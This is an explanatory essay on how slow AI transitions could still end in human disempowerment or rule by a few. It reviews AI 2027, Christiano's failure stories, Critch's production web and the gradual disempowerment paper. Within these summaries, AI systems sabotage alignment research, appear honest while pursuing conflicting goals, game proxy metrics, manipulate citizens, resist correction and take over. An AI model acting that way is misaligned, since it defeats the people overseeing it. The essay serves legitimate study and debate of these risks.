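# Slow AI transitions that still end in human disempowerment or concentrated power

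## Slow takeoff and the hope that slowness gives safety

A slow AI transition is one in which artificial intelligence reshapes work, government and culture over years or decades. A body of work going back to 2019 describes slow transitions that still end badly. In some of it, people in general lose their influence over events gradually, without a coup. In the rest, a small group keeps all the influence for itself. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI instead imagines a system that grows far more capable than people within months and seizes control before anyone can respond. Many readers of such stories reply that technology spreads slowly, that firms and governments will have time to adjust, and that the danger is therefore smaller than it looks.

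Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi warns that a "slow" takeoff may take only a handful of years, and reports the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that a gradual loss of human influence could take five to ten years, which is still a short time for legislatures that can take years to pass one law.

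Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and households, as distinct from its invention. Video calling, for example, worked for years before most doctors offered appointments by video. A counter-scenario is a story of the future that its writer intends, or readers take, as an alternative to a story of sudden AI takeover. It can still end badly, as when one engineer warns that a boiler will explode and another replies that it will leak for ten years until the floor gives way.

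Leverage is the influence people have over powerful actors who need something that people can withhold, such as work, taxes, votes or military service. Bus drivers have leverage when they strike because the city depends on them to run its buses, and they would lose most of it if the buses drove themselves. Accountability is the ability of ordinary people to find out what an institution does, to sanction it and to change it. Parents can hold a school board accountable if they can read its accounts, vote out its members and get a policy reversed, but not if they can only read the accounts.

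### The fast story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the story of sudden takeover that writers respond to most often. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. China steals the weights of the next model, Agent-2 (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a model). OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about fifty times human thinking speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and looking honest, and it has ended up with goals that conflict with its makers' intentions. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and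 a whistleblower goes to the press. A committee of company leaders and officials votes six to four to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The AI systems advise politicians and generals, run a booming robot economy and, in mid-2030, wipe out humanity with biological weapons. In the alternative ending, the company slows down, and a small committee ends up in charge of AI that obeys it.

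The 2027 date in *AI 2027* was always tentative. A note added in November 2025 describes it as the writers' single most likely year at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, called it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since moved back towards the early date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026 as expecting the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, in 2027 "after all". The magazine adds that many premises behind such warnings remain hotly contested.

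### Four steps from slowness to safety

People who find this kind of story implausible, and take comfort from that, are relying on a chain of reasoning. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. AI will change the world slowly, over years or decades.
2. Slow change gives people time.
3. Institutions such as parliaments, courts, regulators and firms will use the time to adapt.
4. The adaptation will serve ordinary people.

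The fourth does not follow from the other three. An institution can have plenty of time, use it skilfully, and still come out of the change serving somebody else. How far the premise of slow change holds depends on what one measures, so that question comes first.

### Capability and diffusion run at different speeds

In 2026, what the best AI systems can do (capability) and what firms and households do with them (diffusion) are changing at very different rates.

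METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete, where length is the time people need to do the task. On its original plot that length doubled every four months, or rose eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

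For another METR study, published on 5 November, four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining the speed of the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even the low end would be a marked acceleration. Outsiders can check the estimate only in part, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

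Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own firms. It reports that the length of real research tasks that models at OpenAI complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's plot would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, so his finding and METR's could both be right. If he is right about everyday research work, firms elsewhere should expect even less from a model than its test scores suggest, which would help explain why adoption trails.

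The best regular source on AI adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the share of all US businesses using AI as 17.3% in the survey covering 3 to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the one covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, a rise of about seven percentage points in under eleven months. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI towards the end of 2029, though adoption seldom grows in a straight line.

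Older figures from the same survey are not comparable with these because the question changed. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. From 17 November 2025 it asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and nobody can say how much of that rise came from the new wording. Under the broader question, the share in those large firms then rose to 40.7% by early October 2026, compared with 21.1% in firms with five to nine employees (both are averages over six surveys). Following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder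 that this used to be called AI, so the 24.6% is the last figure collected under the old name.

Other surveys find much higher adoption, though much of the use is shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. This differs from the Census figure probably because the surveys covered different firms and countries and asked different questions. Yet the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of the bank's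 own small-business programme, who are not typical owners. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The assumption of slow change therefore holds up much better for the spread of AI through the economy than for its capabilities. When capabilities advance faster than they spread, somebody holds the strongest systems long before everyone else does. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and unreleased. AI 2027's summary projects that once AI automates AI research, a lag of a few months between a company's private systems and the public's will become a huge gap in capability, and a small group will make the pivotal decisions with little oversight. Slow adoption across the economy gives the public no extra time to respond to an organisation that already uses the strongest systems.

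### Adaptation for whom?

Even if AI takes twenty years to spread and institutions use that time well, they can adapt to new conditions without continuing to serve the same people. If a city replaces its bus drivers with self-driving buses, fares may fall and the buses may run all night, but the drivers lose the leverage they had from being able to withhold their labor. If a tax office learns to collect from a few AI companies instead of millions of wage earners, its government has one less reason to care what wage earners think. Neither change requires anyone to wish ordinary people harm.

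How much each kind of leverage matters is disputed. thezvi doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and thinks ordinary people already have little effective influence. He sees a stronger check in rulers' need for people to do the work, and in the threat of strikes and rebellion. On either view, leverage shrinks as AI takes over the tasks, so the public has less to bargain with if institutions adapt late. Optimists can rightly reply that workers and voters are still strong in the early years and can use that strength to write protections into law, and that a slow takeoff gives them more of those years than a fast one. Whether this is enough depends on whether people see the need while they can still act on it, and whether the protections last once the powerful no longer need the people who won them.

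*AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff, but in it the government adapts promptly without becoming accountable to the public. After a whistleblower's memo becomes public, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders within weeks. The public has no seat on it, though a fifth of people now name AI as the country's most important problem, and the committee votes to carry on. In the scenario, humans die two and a half years after the last month in which they had a plausible chance of keeping control. During those years most diseases are cured, people receive a luxurious basic income, and few see a reason to object. Fiction isn't evidence of how real governments would behave, but the scenario illustrates how people could have time to act and not use it.

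The arrangements for finding out what AI companies do are still new. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic and say where the company had redacted evidence, which is more than outsiders had before. But Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy, while state laws, agreements with the White House and bills in Congress slowly shape independent auditing. Until those rules have force, knowing what a company is doing, the most basic part of accountability, requires that company's permission.

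### Two bad endings

If adaptation fails ordinary people, the result can take two forms. In one, no human group is in control any more. Firms, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI systems because rivals who do so outperform them, and eventually even chief executives and presidents approve plans they cannot understand. thezvi stresses that competition among the users is enough to cause this, even if the AI systems never malfunction, disobey, revolt or collude with one another.

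In the other ending, a few people hold all the control. AI systems obey them, so they no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers who used to limit rulers' power by refusing to cooperate. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats this as the default outcome if alignment succeeds on *AI 2027*'s timetable, with power passing to a "double-digit number" of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. He expects such a group to be too divided for outright tyranny, and calls the result technofeudalism.

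An ordinary person might not notice much difference between human disempowerment and rule by a few, but the remedies conflict. Putting all powerful AI under one strong human authority guards against a world that nobody controls, but it creates a position from which a few people could rule. Giving everyone powerful AI makes such a position harder to create, but it intensifies the competition that pushes people to give up decisions.

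Several of the slow stories predate *AI 2027*, so they cannot have been replies to it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published one in 2019. The paper that made "gradual disempowerment" a common term came out in January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*, and Alexander names earlier scenarios by the writers L Rudolf L and Josh C. Christiano's story and the 2025 paper both respond to an older picture, which the paper's abstract describes as a "relatively sudden loss of human control to AIs".

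## Two early stories of slow loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano thought AI failure would probably look more ordinary than the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Part I describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which people get what they can measure instead of what they actually want. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence for themselves spread through the economy and the state, and the result is a sudden breakdown. Both parts assume that people fail to solve alignment.

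### When the measure and the goal come apart

Part I depends on a distinction between goals that can be measured quickly and goals that can't. If a campaign wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. If it wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants, somebody has to understand the question, because trial and error doesn't work when no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make measurable goals much easier to reach while progress on the others lags behind. He expects people to respond by choosing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about.

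He gives only the beginning and end of his policing example, but the steps between are easy to imagine. A city wants less crime but cannot observe it directly, so it asks an AI system to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who report feeling safe. At first this works. The system sends patrols to the right streets, burglaries fall, and complaints fall with them.

Then the easy gains run out. The system keeps looking for ways to lower complaints, and a longer complaint form lowers them more easily than another patrol does. Nobody has told it to deceive anyone. Officials notice that hospitals are treating as many stabbings as before, so they ban the longer form and add hospital records to the target. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. But the hospital figure is also a proxy, and the system now searches for ways to improve it.

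After some years of repairs, no official can follow how the rules and the data fit together. The city brings in a second AI system to check the first, and has to train it on something measurable, such as how satisfied the council is with its reports. In Christiano's ending, the police hide their failures, suppress complaints, and coerce and manipulate citizens, who feel safe because the system has become good at reassuring them.

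Complexity is only one reason correction gets harder. Christiano also expects millions of automated systems to oppose large repairs that would damage the simple targets they pursue. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when most people agree that something is. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that once a society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, it has no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

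The city in this example has plenty of time and adapts constantly, but it loses the ability to tell whether its adaptations help the residents, and more time does not restore it.

The story is a thought experiment, and other researchers doubted that its middle stage could last. Carl Shulman argued in the comments that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo manipulation, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that the stage could be short, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later, and that Part I was misleading about this. He had focused on the stage because it included the last moments when people could still have acted. The loss of control in his story is slow in the sense that it happens by degrees, but it may not take decades. He also said that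 the outcome he thought most typical was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The production web

Two years later Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told a story centred on competition between firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). A multipolar world has several powerful actors instead of one.

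His main story begins with competing companies selling "management assistants," software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, even settling disputes. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities link up with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, until the group can run without supplies from outside firms. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops software that improves the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

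People then lose their means of checking on the firms. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Courts offer no remedy because competition law tests for harm to consumers, who are buying wonderful goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which machines need.

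Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the web's firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

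This is why Critch says the process matters more than any single agent in it. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone. Critch calls such a process robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step. In the production web, the process is competition to produce, which rewards anyone who replaces a slower method with a faster one. Shutting down one AI company would leave that reward in place for the next company.

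He does not treat the process as a mind with plans, and he thinks the behaviour of individual systems still matters. He thinks it would help to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what that level is.

One reviewer, who assigns the post to every researcher he mentors, doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object. Most executives surveyed in 2026 had yet to see AI change jobs or productivity at their firms, which gives his doubt some support. Weak competition would delay the production web, but it would prevent it only if something kept competition weak permanently.

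### Would AI that serves its users prevent this?

In the comments under Critch's post, he and Christiano argued at length about whether the production web would still form if every AI system did what its own user intended.

Christiano thought that the network might form but would do no harm. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate, join the network and grow as fast as any other. It would then give the proceeds to the shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean air. If oxygen ran short, AI systems working for people would work hard to secure it. He could not see at what step the shareholders would lose their money, unless the systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense.

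Critch responded with a story about a company board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards have already done the same. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. The system obeys its users throughout, and competition determines what they ask for.

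Christiano replied that an AI that satisfies its board with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He and Critch were therefore partly disagreeing about the meaning of "alignment". Critch treated it as a matter of degree, while Christiano used the word for systems that would still hand back control and resources when asked.

Christiano also argued that looking after people costs a competitor almost nothing. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would lose only about half of their share of world wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point.) Taxes already move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

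Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about small advantages early on. A business culture focused only on output might grow inside one country too gradually to alarm its leaders, and once the country had pulled ahead, its rival would copy the culture. Christiano asked why that culture should win in the first place. He argued that American and Chinese makers of the same product have no reason to cooperate better than their governments do, since a firm that gave away its know-how would lose to one that sold it. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That would explain cheap trade between them, but not why their owners would lose control of the proceeds.

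Shulman added that a handful of governments have the power to stop such a race, and that honest AI advisers would tell them the race was going to kill them. He compared their motive for stopping it to the fear that has prevented nuclear war. But he granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. Critch's personal estimate was a 10% or higher chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single power.

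Each man gave some ground:

- Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the firms in his story. He agreed with Rohin Shah, who was summarising the debate for a newsletter on alignment, that the story would stop being very plausible if people fixed either alignment or coordination. He denied thinking that cooperation alone was the problem.
- Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at striking bargains. He also agreed that research on making cooperation easier can be worthwhile, even for people whose main concern is extinction, but he remained sceptical of most of the technical work Critch favoured.

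Critch and Christiano disagreed about how reliable an AI system would have to be before companies used it. Critch expected companies to settle for a system just reliable enough to give its owner an advantage. Christiano doubted that he and Critch could resolve the question in a comment thread and left it to readers.

Another commenter thought the disagreement was about how much work the board's meetings take. If a few people can correct an AI system in a couple of days, then a society that limits competition and keeps checking could stay safe for a long time. If correcting the system takes as much work as building it did, checking will fail. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expects but the outcome is still worse than he expects. The commenter read it as a case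 where constant checking works for a while and then fails. Christiano replied that every AI system in the story was misaligned, so it does not show helpful systems causing a disaster through competition alone.

Christiano is more convincing on the narrower question, because Critch never shows how owners would lose their property if their AI would return it on request. But the protection Christiano describes reaches shareholders first. People without shares depend on governments continuing to collect the taxes he mentions and spend them on the public. Critch's board example is still a good account of how misaligned AI could come into general use, with each user accepting a little less control than they wanted.

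### The story in 2025

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter for a course on AI safety, presents two scenarios in its appendix, the production web and *AI 2027*. The chapter separates misalignment from what it calls systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into economies and political systems and don't require any single AI system to behave badly. This division is close to Critch's view. Christiano would have classed the production web as misalignment, and Grey and Segerie warn that the categories overlap.

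Critch returned to the theme with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it. It cites the gradual disempowerment paper of that January as related work. Its one example without any intent to kill is a new version of the slow story that gives dates for its events.

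By 2026, many sectors routinely use language models for business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on big-city streets. They are patient and good at keeping secrets, and many people come to regard them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots are a slave race, partly because people have trained many of them to argue that they are sentient. More and more jurisdictions grant some robots rights like those of humans. Politicians all but promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economic figures improve. Some countries let AI systems run for office.

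In 2030 fleets of unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do nearly all the work. They also become the main consumers, so companies earn most of their money by serving robots, and share prices stop tracking how well people live. Human voters are now a minority. In one region after another, landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and food runs short. The machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

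Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid, and the dates already look early. In the Census Bureau's survey, about a quarter of American businesses were using AI for anything in the autumn of 2026, so it can hardly be standard for correspondence in many sectors there. The least plausible step is political, since legislatures would have to give robots the vote within about three years and human majorities would have to let them. But the vignette closes a gap in the production web, where people still had votes and governments could have used the law against the firms earlier. Here, reforms turn the law in the robots' favor, and many voters support them because they believe they are freeing slaves.

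## Gradual disempowerment through economy, culture and state

Christiano's story depends on AI systems having the wrong goals, and Critch's on firms racing one another. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system faithfully served its user. They called this gradual disempowerment. In their view, economies, cultures and states look after people largely because they depend on people to function, and AI could end that dependence. They also presented the argument at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

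It has six claims:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that on the whole give them much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acting on purpose, as when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
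4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people it can drag the others along.
6. If they drift far enough, people will no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe.

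The argument depends mostly on the second claim. When a government decides whether to pay for school meals, voters can demand them, which is explicit alignment. But a government that will need healthy soldiers and taxpayers in fifteen years has a reason to pay even if no voter asks, which is implicit alignment. Kulveit and his co-authors think people overlook implicit alignment because no one has ever seen a society without it.

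thezvi, who endorses the argument, thinks the first claim is too kind to existing institutions. Governments often serve people badly, he writes, and get by because modern economies produce enough surplus to absorb a terrible performance. Dictators have ruled whole nations against their people's wishes, though even they had to keep people alive and able to work and fight. Implicit alignment on this view is a floor, and sometimes a low one.

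The economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans were never in control. thezvi agrees that no single body was ever in charge. But power has always required the cooperation of many people, so they could eventually change or replace a system that failed them badly enough. The gradual disempowerment argument is that people could lose this ability.

### The economy

According to the paper, about 60% of US gross domestic product goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the first describes who receives the country's income and the second what the country spends it on. Together they show why ordinary people matter to firms, which need them both as workers and as customers.

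Earlier machines broke this link only partly. When tractors took over farm work, farmhands moved to factory jobs, and later office jobs, that machines could not do. AI may be different because it could learn the new jobs too.

The paper gives four reasons why firms would switch quickly. The most obvious is competitive pressure. A freight company whose dispatcher approves every route will lose orders to a rival whose software books a lorry in two seconds. The same applies to decisions made by managers and directors. AI is also easier to scale than human labour, which adds to the pressure. A hospital that needs another radiologist must wait many years for one to train or hire one away from another hospital, but a firm with a good AI radiologist can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing.

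Governance gaps also favour replacing workers with software. Labour law sets minimum pay, limits hours and restricts dismissals for human workers. These rules don't apply to software, so they make people more expensive than their replacements. Legislators are also slow to write rules for the software.

Anticipatory disinvestment, the least familiar of the four, means investing less in human skills because AI is expected to make them worthless. A student who thinks software will read X-rays by 2035 won't start a decade of radiology training, and a hospital that expects the same will close its training posts. If the software then turns out to be worse than expected, there will be too few radiologists to read the X-rays without it.

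A chart in the paper shows that automation might raise wages for a while and then make them collapse before machines can do everything. A simple case explains the early rise. Suppose that building a house takes ten tasks, and a hundred workers split evenly among them finish ten houses a month. If machines take over five of the tasks, the workers can move into the other five and finish twenty houses a month. Their pay goes up because nobody can build a house without them.

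Now machines take over four more tasks, leaving only one for people. If there were enough machines to keep up, all hundred workers could do that task and the town would get a hundred houses. But suppose there are only enough machines to keep about half the workers busy on it. The other half must look for work at the nine tasks machines do, at a wage no higher than the cost of a machine doing the same job. Workers can move between the two kinds of work, so the low wage soon applies to everyone, including those doing the task that still needs people.

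The collapse in this example depends on tasks being automated faster than the supply of machines grows. With more machines, wages would hold up until the tenth task was automated, and if there were always new tasks that only people could do, wages might never collapse. The chart therefore shows a possibility, not a forecast. It still matters for the hope that people will react in time, because workers have the most bargaining power while wages are rising, which is when they have the least to complain about.

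Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may grow richer, but their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, that spending would fall from 70% of the economy to 14%, and most firms would be selling to other firms or to AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure what they need. If AI-run businesses outbid people for land, water and electricity, a family whose income has doubled may still be unable to afford food or a home. Income from shares and property could protect some people for longer than wages would.

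### Culture

Culture in this argument means the stories, customs, beliefs and tastes that people pass on to one another. It evolves because people copy a song, a recipe or a religious practice with small changes, and the versions they like or find useful spread further. Until recently culture could spread only through human minds, which limited how harmful it could become. If a cult's fasting starved its members, for example, fewer people were left to pass the practice on.

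AI systems can already write songs and choose who hears them, and increasingly the audience is another AI system. If people let software do their shopping, sellers will write product descriptions for the software, keep whatever wording sells and drop the rest. After enough rounds, the wording that spreads might mean nothing to a human reader. Beliefs about politics, or about what people owe to machines, could change in the same way if AI systems did most of the writing and reading. Beliefs that were bad for people would then no longer die out with their human followers, because AI systems would keep spreading them.

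Speed makes this harder to correct. Societies have usually had decades to develop habits and laws against something new and harmful, as they did with cheap spirits, but a company can test thousands of versions of a message in an afternoon.

In the relative case, people still sing, worship and argue, perhaps with better entertainment than ever, but most of the culture around them develops without them. In the absolute case, the material that shapes their opinions works against their interests, and they can't recognise this or spread another view. They might come to agree, for example, that using good land to feed people is wasteful.

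This is the least concrete part of the argument. Critics of the paper point out that people will still choose what to read and watch, and that persuasive AI is available to every side, so it would not obviously favour ideas that disempower people. The best reply concerns companionship, one of the human roles that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to fill. Someone who takes advice every evening from a commercial product is still choosing, but the company that tunes the product influences what that person comes to want.

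### The state

Rulers need money, staff and soldiers, and until now they have had to get all three from their populations. Taxes on a few AI companies could replace the money they get from the public. Replacing staff and soldiers with AI could also remove people who are able to refuse orders. A clerk can delay an order she thinks is wrong, or tell a journalist about it. A president who wants troops to clear a square needs several hundred people to obey, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd.

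Kulveit, a co-founder of the ACS Research Group, argues in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* that states that no longer need their citizens' taxes or military service are less likely to be democratic.

People could also lose control of the law. Politicians may ask AI systems which bills to pass, how to word them, and eventually what existing law means. They would still cast the votes, but their role could become a formality, like that of the British King, in whose name the government acts.

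Governments would also have reasons to hand work over to AI. If one army lets AI choose targets and move supplies, its enemies will be slower unless they do the same. Permits, benefits and tax returns cost less to process without clerks, and voters like fast service. Under relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably in a state run this way, with good services, little crime and regular elections that change very little. Under absolute disempowerment, the state gains nothing from keeping people free or even fed, and they cannot force it to.

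### One factory town

People under pressure in one of these systems could turn to another for help. They could ask the state to protect their jobs, for instance, or organise a boycott to influence firms. According to the paper, though, pressure in one system also weakens the help the others can offer. A firm with no human workers can buy advertising and lobbyists as effectively as any other firm with the same money.

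CBS News illustrates the first step with an invented company, Hammer Co. Its owner likes her staff and has known their families for years. Then a technology company releases Hammer Bots, which make hammers faster and more cheaply, and a competitor buys them. Most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner has to replace her workers or go out of business, so she replaces them.

A town where Hammer Co. is the largest employer illustrates the rest of the paper's argument. The laid-off workers ask the town council to tax the robots and require a minimum number of human staff. Before the layoffs, the council got its revenue from many households and shops. Now the shops are struggling and most of the revenue comes from Hammer Co. When the company points out that the next county has no such tax, the council drops the plan.

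The workers appeal to public opinion instead. A stigma can badly hurt an industry, partly because it makes recruitment difficult, but Hammer Co. no longer recruits. Companies that invest heavily in the most advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites, so the workers have to campaign against robots on platforms whose owners profit from robots. A strike is impossible because the company has no workers left. A boycott does little, since the former workers have less to spend and the company's main customer is a building firm that has also automated.

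Meanwhile the council is short of money and buys software to handle permits and benefits. It lets go of the clerks, including the one who used to phone people when their forms had mistakes. After a few years hardly anyone in town remembers how to make a hammer or process a claim. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they don't practise, and that when the system goes wrong, no human can fix it.

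The remedy that does work is for the national government to tax AI profits and pay every resident a basic income, which lets people in the town pay their rent again. But the government they now rely on for income doesn't depend on them. Politicians can end the payments when they choose, and residents have lost much of what they could once withhold in response, such as their labor.

Nobody in the town wanted this outcome, and no machine disobeyed. The story's weak point is that a national government could have stopped the county next door from undercutting the town. The story therefore needs national governments to fail as well, and the argument that they would rests on rivalry between countries. thezvi thinks they probably would fail. He argues that anyone who doubts countries could agree to pause AI development should have even less hope that they could agree to restrict its use, which would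 mean policing every firm and household that would gain from it.

### Responses without a plan

Kulveit and his co-authors propose four kinds of response, including measuring how much influence people are losing and limiting the influence of AI. Their suggestions for limiting AI's influence include a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates, human oversight of important decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and cultural norms that disapprove of AI acting with too little accountability.

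The third is to strengthen people's influence. This could mean faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in law and science, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as fast as other AI systems bargain. The last is research into what they call ecosystem alignment, or how a whole society of people and AI systems, not just a single system, can keep serving human values.

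Kulveit and colleagues admit that these are only beginnings. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

thezvi supports most of the list and expects little from it. Measurement tells a government that something is wrong but not what to do next. An AI system that may not own property can pay a person to own it on its behalf. Human overseers will know that they can't follow the decisions they approve, and that they will probably lose their jobs if they keep slowing things down. He sees more promise in solving alignment first and then asking the aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, though he wouldn't want it to be the main plan, because by then people might already have taken steps they couldn't reverse. Putting powerful models in everyone's hands could be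 one of them.

Mitchell suggests a more modest step that companies could take today. The technology industry tries to remove friction, meaning anything that makes a user stop and think. She would put some back, at fixed points where a person has to look at the work before it continues. In the factory town, this would have kept a few people who understood hammers, but it would have cost money, and the competitor would not have paid for it unless the law made everyone do so.

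### Would honest advisers help?

Some alignment researchers object that if AI systems are honest and wise, and really do serve their users, people can ask them whether humans are losing control. The systems would warn a chief executive that handing her company over to AI was reckless. They would tell voters that an agency had drifted from its purpose, and the voters could vote to change it. If a few firms went astray anyway, everyone else would have excellent legal advice on suing them.

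A first reply was that firms couldn't wait for people to think the advice over, because if software can simulate a management meeting in seconds, a company that holds a real one every time will lose. This misses the point because, as the researchers who raised the objection explained, a company can let AI make its daily decisions and still ask it once a month whether the owners would be happy with where things are going.

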